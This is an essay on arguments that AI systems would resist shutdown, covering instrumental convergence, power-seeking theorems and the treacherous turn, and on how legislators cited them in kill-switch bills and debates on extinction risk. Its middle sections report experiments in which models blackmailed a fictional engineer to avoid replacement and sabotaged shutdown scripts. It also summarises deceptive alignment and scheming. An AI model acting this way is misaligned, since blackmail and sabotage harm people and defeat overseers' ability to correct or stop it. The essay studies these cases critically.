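In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took care to prevent it, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means. The argument for expecting resistance to shutdown runs as follows:

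1. Some AI systems will make plans and pursue goals over long periods.
2. Whatever the goal, such a system is more likely to achieve it if it stays on, keeps the same goal and gains money, computing power and influence.
3. A capable system will work this out.
4. It will therefore try to stay on and gain those things, unless it cares about something that outweighs them.
5. If it is capable enough, people will be unable to stop it.

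In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to avoid this conclusion by making the machine value being switched off. If the machine values shutdown less than carrying on, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it values shutdown more, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. If designers balance the two exactly, it has no reason to keep the button working.

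Stuart Russell and colleagues offered a more hopeful answer in 2016. Suppose a robot is unsure whether people want it to take some action. It estimates a 90 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to them and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting a person decide is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the person will stop the robot in the bad case. So the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working, but only while it is unsure what people want, and only if the person judges well.

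Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to put the claim about staying on and gaining resources on a mathematical footing. They modelled a machine's situation as a set of states, each with a reward, and defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the total reward that the best plan would earn from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the goals the machine might have. Power in this sense is the ability to get whatever one turns out to want. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of assigning the rewards. A machine that is switched off cannot move to any other state, so being switched off gives it little power by this measure.

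Suppose a patient machine can settle permanently in any one of five states, four running and one off. If we assign five different rewards to these states at random, the off state has a one in five chance of getting the highest, so the machine does best by staying on under 80 per cent of possible goals. With 99 running states and one off state, that rises to 99 per cent.

### Thorstad's objections

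The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it whatever the consequences. Money would help with most of what Thorstad wants, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument leads to catastrophe only if machines want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds no good argument that a wide range of intelligent agents would want power that much.

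Thorstad's objection to the mathematics replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless ones called Dreamland, where a machine can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. With 96 such states and four running ones, the same count implies that 96 per cent of goals favour Dreamland. Either designers could remove the danger by telling machines about Dreamland, or a sensible machine would see that all its states amount to much the same thing, in which case counting states reveals little about what any machine will do. There are also many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but most people would help because upbringing does not instil values at random, and neither does training.

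This seems right about the theorem, and Turner has largely conceded the point. He has written that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the paper because it might mislead people into treating ideal plans as a guide to how trained systems behave.

Thorstad is less persuasive about training. Researchers have collected many cases of systems that earned a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. For example, a simulated agent rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple and that language models understand what people mean. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs faster. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of how it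 would act. In the blackmail experiments described below, some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat.

The paper also holds the argument to a higher standard than it needs to meet. Thorstad attacks the version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who claims only that "some" misaligned systems will seek power over people, and one would be enough if it were sufficiently capable. There is still reason to expect resistance to shutdown from systems whose training has given them strong goals and weak scruples. Only experiments can show how common such systems are.

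### Parliament without the paperclips

No one mentioned paperclips in the Lords debate of 24 July 2023, although it was a natural place for the thought experiment to appear. According to Hansard (2023), Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted Bostrom on the need for AI developers and safety researchers to be on the same side, and reported Yudkowsky's view that humanity can now only "die with dignity". Lord Ravensdale, who opened the debate, compared superintelligence to the arrival of Hernán Cortés in Mexico in 1519, when a few hundred men conquered an empire of millions.

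That comparison also shows how a more capable party might take over, but it replaces an indifferent machine with conquerors who wanted gold and land. It leaves out the many thousands of indigenous allies Cortés needed. An AI system might need a lot of human help too, which would give people more chances to stop it.

Six months earlier, Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, had told MPs that advanced AI "could kill everyone". He was giving evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The Independent compared his warning to the paperclip maximiser and credited the idea to Bostrom, but the passage it quoted was about a dog. A dog that gets treats for good behaviour learns to behave well, unless it finds the treat cupboard and can help itself. A machine trained by rewards might similarly take control of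 the rewards, and would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking them back. The dog example is much easier to explain than the paperclip maximiser, and the trainer's goal in it is a sensible one.

Bostrom appeared in person that October as a witness for the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and diplomacy* (2023). General web searches turn up no legislator or witness using the paperclip example in Hansard or in American hearings, but they don't cover every transcript or piece of written evidence, so it would not be surprising if somebody had used it. The example is awkward for a peer with four minutes to speak, because it requires explaining why a superintelligence would want paperclips before getting to the danger.

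### The plug that cannot be pulled

In January 2026, Lord Fairfax told the Lords that people talk about pulling the plug on such systems, but that the systems "simply would not allow us" to do it. He gave *Ex Machina* as an illustration (Hansard). Later that month, Lord Strasburger came closer to the original argument by describing a machine that seeks resources and protection from shutdown. This is instrumental convergence, though he did not use the term or mention paperclips.

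*Ex Machina* is a better illustration than Lord Fairfax's summary suggests. In Alex Garland's film, the inventor of an android called Ava plans to wipe her memory and build an improved model. Ava cannot simply refuse, so she persuades a young programmer to feel sorry for her and reprogram the doors, then escapes and leaves him locked in. The film is useful to legislators because it shows that the weak point can be a person with access to the controls. It also gives Ava a face and a wish for freedom, though the argument requires neither. According to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, Senator Richard Blumenthal had already said in July 2023 that people were riveted by "the science-fiction image" of a device out of control.

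Other peers described systems that people could switch off but depended on too heavily to do so. In the 2023 debate Lord Rees of Ludlow, an astrophysicist, was less worried about a takeover by superintelligence than about dependence on networks whose failure could spread around the world. In January 2026 Baroness Kidron said that AI becomes unsafe when it is part of infrastructure that the state "can neither inspect nor exit". In the same debate Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, who doubted much of the talk about human-level AI, described a power cut in Berlin that week that had hit 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes. Many waited days to be reconnected. If hospitals and banks came to rely on an AI system as they rely on electricity, its operators might hesitate to switch it off even if it did nothing to stop them.

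### The blackmail test

By 2026 legislators could also cite an experiment that Anthropic described in its May 2025 safety report for the model Claude Opus 4. Researchers told the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to company emails. The emails showed that the company would soon replace it with a newer AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

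The researchers designed the situation so that the model could either accept its replacement or try blackmail. In one version, the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's values, but Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs. When it had other options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to managers.

On 20 June Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. This time the model read that an executive was going to wipe it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's, blackmail almost disappeared.

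These results show that safety training in early 2025 did not reliably stop leading models from doing something seriously wrong when the situation pushed them towards it. They do not measure how likely blackmail is in ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for a situation that would produce it. Anthropic said it knew of no such case outside tests.

The results are also weaker support for instrumental convergence than they first appear. A machine that pursued only its goal should favour being replaced by a more capable successor with the same values, because the successor would serve the goal better. Claude Opus 4's conduct looks more like that of a frightened employee in a thriller. The many thrillers in its training data may explain this, though the harm to the engineer would be much the same whatever the cause.

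It is also unclear how far the models believed the scenario was real. In one variation, Claude Opus 4 had to state whether it thought it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If its statements were sincere, a low score on such a test may mean only that the model has recognised the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, hardly ever used blackmail in these scenarios, but it also remarked much more often that it seemed to be in a test.

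Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only seven when Palisade told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models stopped resisting if told clearly that shutdown took priority over the problems. That suggests confusion about what the user wanted more than a will to survive. However, Palisade later reported that some models, including xAI's Grok 4, still interfered when told explicitly not to.

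### How legislators described it

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, raised the blackmail test at a House hearing on 25 June 2025, five days after Anthropic published the larger study. Raja Krishnamoorthi had described the machines in his film clip as "a form of artificial general intelligence" at the same hearing, according to the transcript from U.S. Congress (2025). In the account thezvi reproduces, Dunn asked about a paper in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer" in a test scenario. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was there as a witness.

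Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park told the Lords in January 2026 that "we have already had a glimpse of what losing control looks like". He said that "in an experiment" an Anthropic system had responded to news of its coming shutdown by trying to blackmail the engineer in charge. He did not mention that the engineer was fictional or that the researchers had closed off the system's other options. The researchers remained in control and could have ended each run at any time. The test suggested how a model might behave if it had a chance to prevent its shutdown, but did not show that it could succeed.

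Three weeks later the Bishop of Hereford said that "early experimental examples of super AI" had put their own survival first, even threatening their programmers with blackmail. He wanted an international moratorium until people could give machines wisdom and love, "with the protections to shut them down safely". The finding concerned Claude Opus 4, a commercial product that anyone can use and that makes mistakes a competent adult would not. It was not a superintelligence, or close to one. The bishop's phrase described a machine that did not exist, which may have made his conclusion seem better supported than it was. An accurate description would arguably have worried his listeners more, since some of them may have been using the software.

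Later in the same debate, Lord Markham said that AI "has taken to blackmail" (Hansard), which suggests habitual behaviour. By then the May 2025 report was eight months old and newer models were doing much better on the test. None of the three peers gave a rate or named the model, so listeners could not check whether the finding was still current.

### A legal duty to have an off switch

Lawmakers asked for off switches long before the blackmail test. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, which opens with Frankenstein's monster, advised designers to include "kill switches". The EU's AI Act has a milder version, which requires makers of high-risk systems to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

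California came closest to requiring developers to be able to shut down the most advanced models. In August 2024, its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer.

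Critics and some newspapers called it the "kill switch" bill, although the developer, not the government, would have controlled the switch. The nickname also drew attention to the bill's most awkward problem, which was that a company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot switch off other people's copies. Developers of open models feared that the bill would make their work illegal. Wiener amended it so that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer still controlled. This answered the objection, but it meant that a full shutdown might leave thousands of copies running.

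Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. California's next law on frontier models, passed in 2025, has no shutdown requirement.

Thorstad cites SB 1047 as a sign of how much policy is now based on fears of existential risk, and asks for an argument strong enough to justify it. A requirement to be able to shut a model down can be justified by a much weaker argument. The harms listed in the bill included attacks with biological weapons and very costly cyberattacks, and an operator would want to be able to stop a model that was helping with either, even if the model had no goals.

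Legislators have revived the idea since the veto, notably in the bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Lord Markham told peers that Britain should investigate kill switches and offer any that worked "to the world". The rogue states and terrorists he feared would presumably refuse such a switch or remove it. Lord Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, "as with nuclear power plants". Lord Leong, replying for the government, did not answer that question.

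Lord Goldsmith's comparison with nuclear plants shows, perhaps unintentionally, that stopping safely can take more than a switch. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of its full output. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, and three melted down after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling. A data centre has no such heat to get rid of, but it may host payroll systems and medical records alongside the dangerous model, so a plan for an emergency shutdown would have to cover those too. SB 1047 included a requirement that developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

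A model is also much easier to move than a reactor. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Switching off a building stops only the copies running there. If a system or a thief had already copied the file, the operator would have to find every other machine capable of running it.

Even so, a duty to have a switch would force companies to know where their models were running, decide in advance who could stop them, practise a shutdown, and arrange for customers to cope with one. This preparation would help with ordinary faults and criminal misuse, but much less against the machine in Bostrom's argument, which would try to look harmless until nobody could stop it.

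If a system is not capable enough to resist being switched off, the most likely reason for a switch to fail is that nobody presses it. A company might lose millions of dollars an hour by shutting down its main product, and the first signs of trouble would probably be ambiguous. SB 1047 would have required developers to write down in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown. That requirement might have been more useful than the switch itself, although the term "kill switch" does not bring it to mind.

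## The extinction statement and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Lord Goldsmith compared data centres with nuclear power plants, but the alignment community's best-known nuclear comparison is with nuclear war. It appears in the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 as the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories endorsed a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." A British prime minister and a president of the European Commission have since read it out in full.

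### Why the statement is so short

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" it. For most of his career, he said, researchers had treated human extinction as taboo and feared for their jobs if they raised it.

The pause letter of March 2023 had more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted a statement that people could sign even if they disagreed about the exact danger or how to address it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes him as saying that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed the one-sentence statement to a few famous researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left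 Google. It then circulated at the big AI companies, where some employees signed. By the day of release, more than 350 people had signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders.

Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) suggests that the statement's lack of detail attracted the chief executives, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. The description fits the text, but it doesn't establish why they signed. Earlier that month, Altman had told the Senate that AI needed regulation, and he supported government licences for the largest models.

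Some signatories were experts on pandemics or nuclear dangers, the other two risks the statement named. They included Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission; Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief; and Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford. A few signatories were legislators, such as Ted Lieu in Congress and Lord Fairfax of Cameron in the House of Lords.

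The one-sentence statement does not explain how AI might kill everyone, when it might happen or what anyone should do about it. Neither does its short preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted was more than twice as long. The preamble's stated aims are to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge", meaning that worried experts would know how many others were worried too. In the forum announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme.

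The word "alongside" is ambiguous. On a strict reading, the signatories claim only that preventing extinction by AI deserves the sort of priority that people give to preventing pandemics and nuclear war, not that extinction by AI is as likely as those events. But the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim that many signatories may not have held.

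### Officials who quoted it

In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the extinction statement in full to the European Parliament on 13 September. She then asked members to adopt the AI Act quickly, proposed an international panel of experts, and announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups. The statement cannot have inspired the AI Act, because the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, before the statement existed.

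Six weeks later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023) quoted the sentence in full at the Royal Society in London. He immediately added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He announced the AI Safety Institute and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) left these qualifications out of its headline and credited Sunak with a comparison of scale he had not made.

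The Bletchley declaration, issued a week later, refers to "catastrophic" harm but does not contain the word "extinction". Sunak could quote the statement on his own authority, but the declaration needed the agreement of governments as different as those of the United States and China.

When the House of Lords debated controllable AI on 8 January 2026, Lord Goldsmith read out the full sentence and told peers that experts had signed it "recently", although it was more than two and a half years old. Baroness Ritchie cited the signatures of the three chief executives. Lord Fairfax quoted only the first half, omitting pandemics and nuclear war, and said that AI should be "the" global priority, not just "a" global priority. He attributed the words to Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives, but did not mention that he had signed the statement himself. Two of the signatories, Hinton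 and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, won their Nobel Prizes in 2024, after the statement's release. Baroness Cass said that she could drop some of her quotations because the committee had already heard them.

Some of these speakers used the statement to support opposing policies. Sunak used it to introduce a research institute and a decision not to legislate yet, while Lord Fairfax used it to ask for a ban on superintelligence. The signatories had deliberately left out a remedy, and each politician supplied one. The link between the statement and Sunak's institute is also uncertain, because in April 2023, a month before the statement, his government had already announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute.

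### Five comparisons and their institutions

People who compare AI with an older danger usually propose a copy of the institution that deals with it.

| Comparison | Existing model | What it does or did | Who proposed a version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons | Altman and two OpenAI colleagues |
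| Climate change | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses published research for governments | von der Leyen, Sunak |
| Particle physics | CERN | Runs a laboratory that many countries share | Various researchers and EU officials |
| Alien life | SETI Institute | Searches for signs of intelligence beyond Earth | Omaar |
| Embryo research | The Warnock committee | Recommended legal limits on experiments | Baroness Harding |

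These pairings are habitual, but speakers can depart from them. In her Bletchley speech, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), von der Leyen used the history of the atomic bomb to argue for independent scientists who are free to call out risks, and did not mention inspectors. She took the idea of publishing and investigating every serious incident from aviation, and the idea of shared alerts from cybersecurity.

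The climate panel was the first of these models that governments copied. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that countries had agreed to nominate experts and that Yoshua Bengio would chair the first report. A month later, Omaar warned the Senate forum that such a panel might produce "a brittle consensus in a thin research environment". Climate scientists understand why carbon dioxide warms the planet, while research on AI safety is young. Omaar also feared that politics would distort the findings.

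The report that Bengio's group published in January 2025 partly avoided the first problem by describing where experts disagreed. Its writers also had the final say on the wording, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel on AI. Neither body can compel anyone to act. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by well over half since the IPCC was founded in 1988. The lack of power to compel action may be part of why such bodies appeal to governments that have not decided whether to regulate.

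CERN lets countries share machines that none of them would buy alone. It does not regulate anyone, although Omaar groups "a CERN for AI" with plans to coordinate regulation. A shared AI laboratory could study safety or help its members build more powerful systems. When von der Leyen compared planned AI "gigafactories" to CERN in February 2025, she was mainly worried about Europe falling behind.

### Omaar's search for artificial general intelligence

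Omaar's own suggestion was a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute. It would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it, watch for any system that passed, and plan whom to notify. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. Omaar liked that the institute could prepare for AGI without assuming it was close.

An agreed definition would be useful. Viscount Camrose, replying for the Conservatives on 8 January 2026, complained that governments, companies and researchers all mean different things by AGI. Three weeks later Lord Tarassenko offered the Lords a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, and said that general-purpose AI had reached only the lowest level, roughly that of an unskilled person. DeepMind's researchers had made that assessment in 2023, about the chatbots of the time. A SAGI Institute would have to repeat its tests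 constantly to give legislators up-to-date answers.

The comparison with aliens fails because access to the evidence differs. Radio astronomers search for signals that nobody on Earth controls, so anyone with a good enough telescope can check a claim. An AI company would know about its own system months before outsiders did, and might have financial reasons to announce AGI early or late. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, because parts of their contract depended on it. This arrangement is close to what Omaar proposed, but it protects Microsoft rather than the public.

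Detection may also come too late. Astronomers who find a distant civilisation would probably have years to decide on a reply, whereas a company could put AGI to work the day it passed the test. Stuart Russell's joke about sending aliens an out-of-office message, which Lord Clement-Jones retold in the January debate, uses the same comparison in the opposite way, because it assumes that the aliens' message has already arrived.

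### The 14-day rule

In 1984 the Warnock committee recommended its 14-day limit on embryo research, which Parliament put into law in 1990. Baroness Harding told the Lords that embryos could survive for only "a couple of days" at the time. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath repeated the figure on 29 January, praising Warnock for thinking through the moral question before the technology existed. The figure is too low, since by 1971 Robert Edwards and colleagues had grown human embryos to the stage they reach after about five days. But Warnock did set the limit decades before researchers could exceed it, as they did not get close to 14 days until 2016.

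The rule has succeeded partly because it is simple. Anyone can count days, and around day 14 a visible line of cells forms, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. AI has no such marker. The closest legal equivalent is a threshold of computing operations, such as the 10²⁵ above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. This threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

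British embryologists also worked in Britain and needed British licences, whereas a commission in London could not bind a company in California. It might still persuade other governments, as Warnock's did. More than a dozen countries now have a 14-day limit on embryo research in their laws or guidelines, though an American ethics board had already proposed the same limit in 1979.

Lord Tarassenko supported Baroness Harding's idea and suggested that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, could host an ethics commission. He preferred this to a moratorium, which he thought unenforceable. Lord Hunt, by contrast, cited Warnock in support of a moratorium. Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach to AI eight years earlier and that nothing had come of it. The ministers who replied to the two January debates did not take up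 the approach.

### The treaties peers cited

Lord Hunt told sceptics that countries had reached agreements in worse times. He gave two examples, a "landmark nuclear de-escalation treaty" of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s, which over 98 per cent of countries have ratified. The first was presumably the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. It worked for three decades, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

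The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better model for AI because it had to cover private industry. Many chemicals that can be used to make weapons are also used to make plastics, medicines or pesticides, so the convention's inspectors visit commercial factories as well as military sites. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, which shows how much the convention depends on governments making full declarations.

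Lord Clement-Jones preferred the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. About two dozen countries signed it in 1987 and the last joined in 2009, though he said that every country had signed within two years. The protocol still worked, partly because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes, but nobody has a substitute for superintelligence to offer the companies that want to build it.

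### How far AI resembles a nuclear weapon

Lord Markham argued against the nuclear comparison on 29 January. He said that building a bomb takes enriched uranium, massive infrastructure and the resources of a state, and that other countries can see it happening, yet North Korea still built one. He thought superintelligence would take much less to build and be much easier to hide.

He is right about a finished model, because someone can copy it while the owner still has it, and the owner may never find out. Inspectors can weigh a country's nuclear material and notice a loss, since the IAEA estimates that a first bomb takes roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. But making a leading model is hard to hide, because companies do it in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. Al-Qaeda could not build such a data centre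 in secret. It might conceivably steal a model, which companies can guard against with better security.

Nuclear tests are also easier to detect than AI training runs. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and an international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does answering customers' questions, and an observer outside the building would struggle to tell which the computers were doing. Governments therefore depend on what developers tell them. Lord Tarassenko noted that the AI Security Institute tests models only under voluntary agreements, and he asked the government to consider requiring companies to give the institute access to their models.

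States built the first nuclear weapons in secret, whereas companies build the most advanced AI and sell it to the public. This makes AI easier to control in one way, since a government can regulate a company on its territory without negotiating with a rival power, but control would also deprive the public of something useful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, addressed a similar difficulty with nuclear energy by promising peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounced the bomb. An AI treaty might need a bargain of that kind.

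An AI treaty copied from the nuclear system would have a serious gap. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily. An AI version would require inspections in nearly every country except the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

The bomb's designers could also estimate what it would do before they built it, and after Hiroshima nobody could doubt the mechanism. Experts dispute how AI would cause a catastrophe. Omaar quotes researchers who wrote, in reporting a 2020 survey, that it was "no longer clear" which scenarios experts found most plausible. Krueger gave the Canadian committee one mechanism, in which a small error in a superintelligence's goals leads it to take resources that people need to survive. He also expected AI to replace people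 in work and politics if companies did keep control of it for a while. Inspectors could look for signs of the first danger inside a laboratory, but the second would happen openly through ordinary business decisions.

Even if the comparison were exact, the nuclear precedent would offer limited comfort. Hendrycks said in the press release that the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce the risks of nuclear war. But the IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that, while Lord Fairfax and Krueger both think there may be only about five years left to act. Hendrycks also wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. One result was Albert Einstein's letter of August 1939, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be working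 on a bomb and urged him to speed up American research.

### Chips as the new uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Lord Goldsmith told peers that leading AI systems depend on chips made with scarce lithography machines, which print the circuits, and asked who should have access to them. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips. Krueger told the Canadian committee that governments could stop superintelligence by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that produce them, though he acknowledged there might be cheaper ways.

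Like enriched uranium, chips are physical, countable and very hard to make. An inspector can tell a power station's fuel from a bomb's by how enriched the uranium is. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, fuel for most power stations less than 5 per cent, and weapons material usually around 90 per cent. But the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one, so inspectors would have to look at how many chips work together and for how long.

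California's vetoed bill, for example, had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run makes use of 40 per cent of that. The run then needs

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 30,000 such chips would finish in a little over three months, and one with 3,000 would need more than two and a half years. An inspectorate that knew where every large group of chips was could therefore rule out many secret projects.

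Better training methods would weaken this control. If researchers reach the same performance with a tenth of the operations, the smaller company could also finish in three months. Weapon designers also learned to use less plutonium, but physics sets a minimum, and nobody knows the equivalent minimum for AI. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the comparison with fissile material holds best before a dangerous model exists. Lord Leong, replying for the government on 8 January, mentioned chips only as something Britain should make and use more of.

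### Present harms

Others shared Deborah Raji's fear that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that the prime minister was still too focused on speculative catastrophes. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru criticised warnings about out-of-control AI from people who had invested billions of dollars in the companies building it. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and the Center's press release called it "crucial" to address the harms AI was already causing.

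The debate of 8 January 2026 supports Hendrycks, though it is only one debate. In under an hour, peers discussing superintelligence also raised talking teddy bears, suicides by people who had grown attached to chatbots, a £240 million defence contract with the American software company Palantir, and flood warnings. Lord Leong made his firmest promises about chatbots and children, and pointed out that the regulator Ofcom can already fine companies up to 10 per cent of their revenue. On loss of control, he mostly offered research.

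The history of the AI Safety Institute gives the critics a better case. Sunak promised in October 2023 that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. The government said the new priorities were national security and crime, and gave chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and child abuse images as examples. Most of these are also present or near-term dangers, so bias was not displaced by extinction. Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out the public's other concerns, but no experiment can show what a government would have decided without the extinction statement.

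## Loss of control and scheming as legal definitions

California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for failing to report that it lost control of a model and that someone died or was injured as a result. "Loss of control", a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, has become the official name for much of what the alignment community fears. A bill before the US Senate separately defines "scheming", an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.

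### From "treacherous turn" to "loss of control"

The alignment community's own terms were more dramatic. In an "AI takeover", AI systems seize power from humanity. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and stops once it is too strong for them to do either. People therefore could not use its good behaviour in tests to predict what it would do later.

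In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a version of this for trained neural networks and called it "deceptive alignment". They imagined a model that has acquired its own goal, understands what its trainers reward, and behaves accordingly so that further training won't change the goal. Ajeya Cotra wrote about such models as "schemers" in 2021, and Joe Carlsmith published the report *Scheming AIs* in 2023.

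"Loss of control" is easier for officials to use than "scheming" because it describes what happens to people and leaves the cause open, whereas "scheming" describes a machine with a plan. The term was also familiar because investigators already used it for aircraft and car accidents. The UK government listed loss of control alongside misuse and societal harms in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which it published shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit.

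The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by a group that Yoshua Bengio chaired, reserved the term "loss of control" for hypothetical scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A House of Lords Library briefing explains the two ways the report says this could happen. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising a system properly because its decisions are too fast or complex, they trust it too much, or competitors are automating faster. In active loss of control, the system itself undermines human control, which may be what its designers wanted or may result from misalignment.

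The Library wrote its briefing for the Lords debate of 8 January 2026 because of a warning from MI5. On 16 October 2025 the agency's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, mentioned "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" in his annual speech on threats to Britain. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and that AI might never "mean" people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. He cited no incident and described the risk as a future one. In the debate, the warning had an advantage over the extinction statement because McCallum neither campaigned about AI nor sold it.

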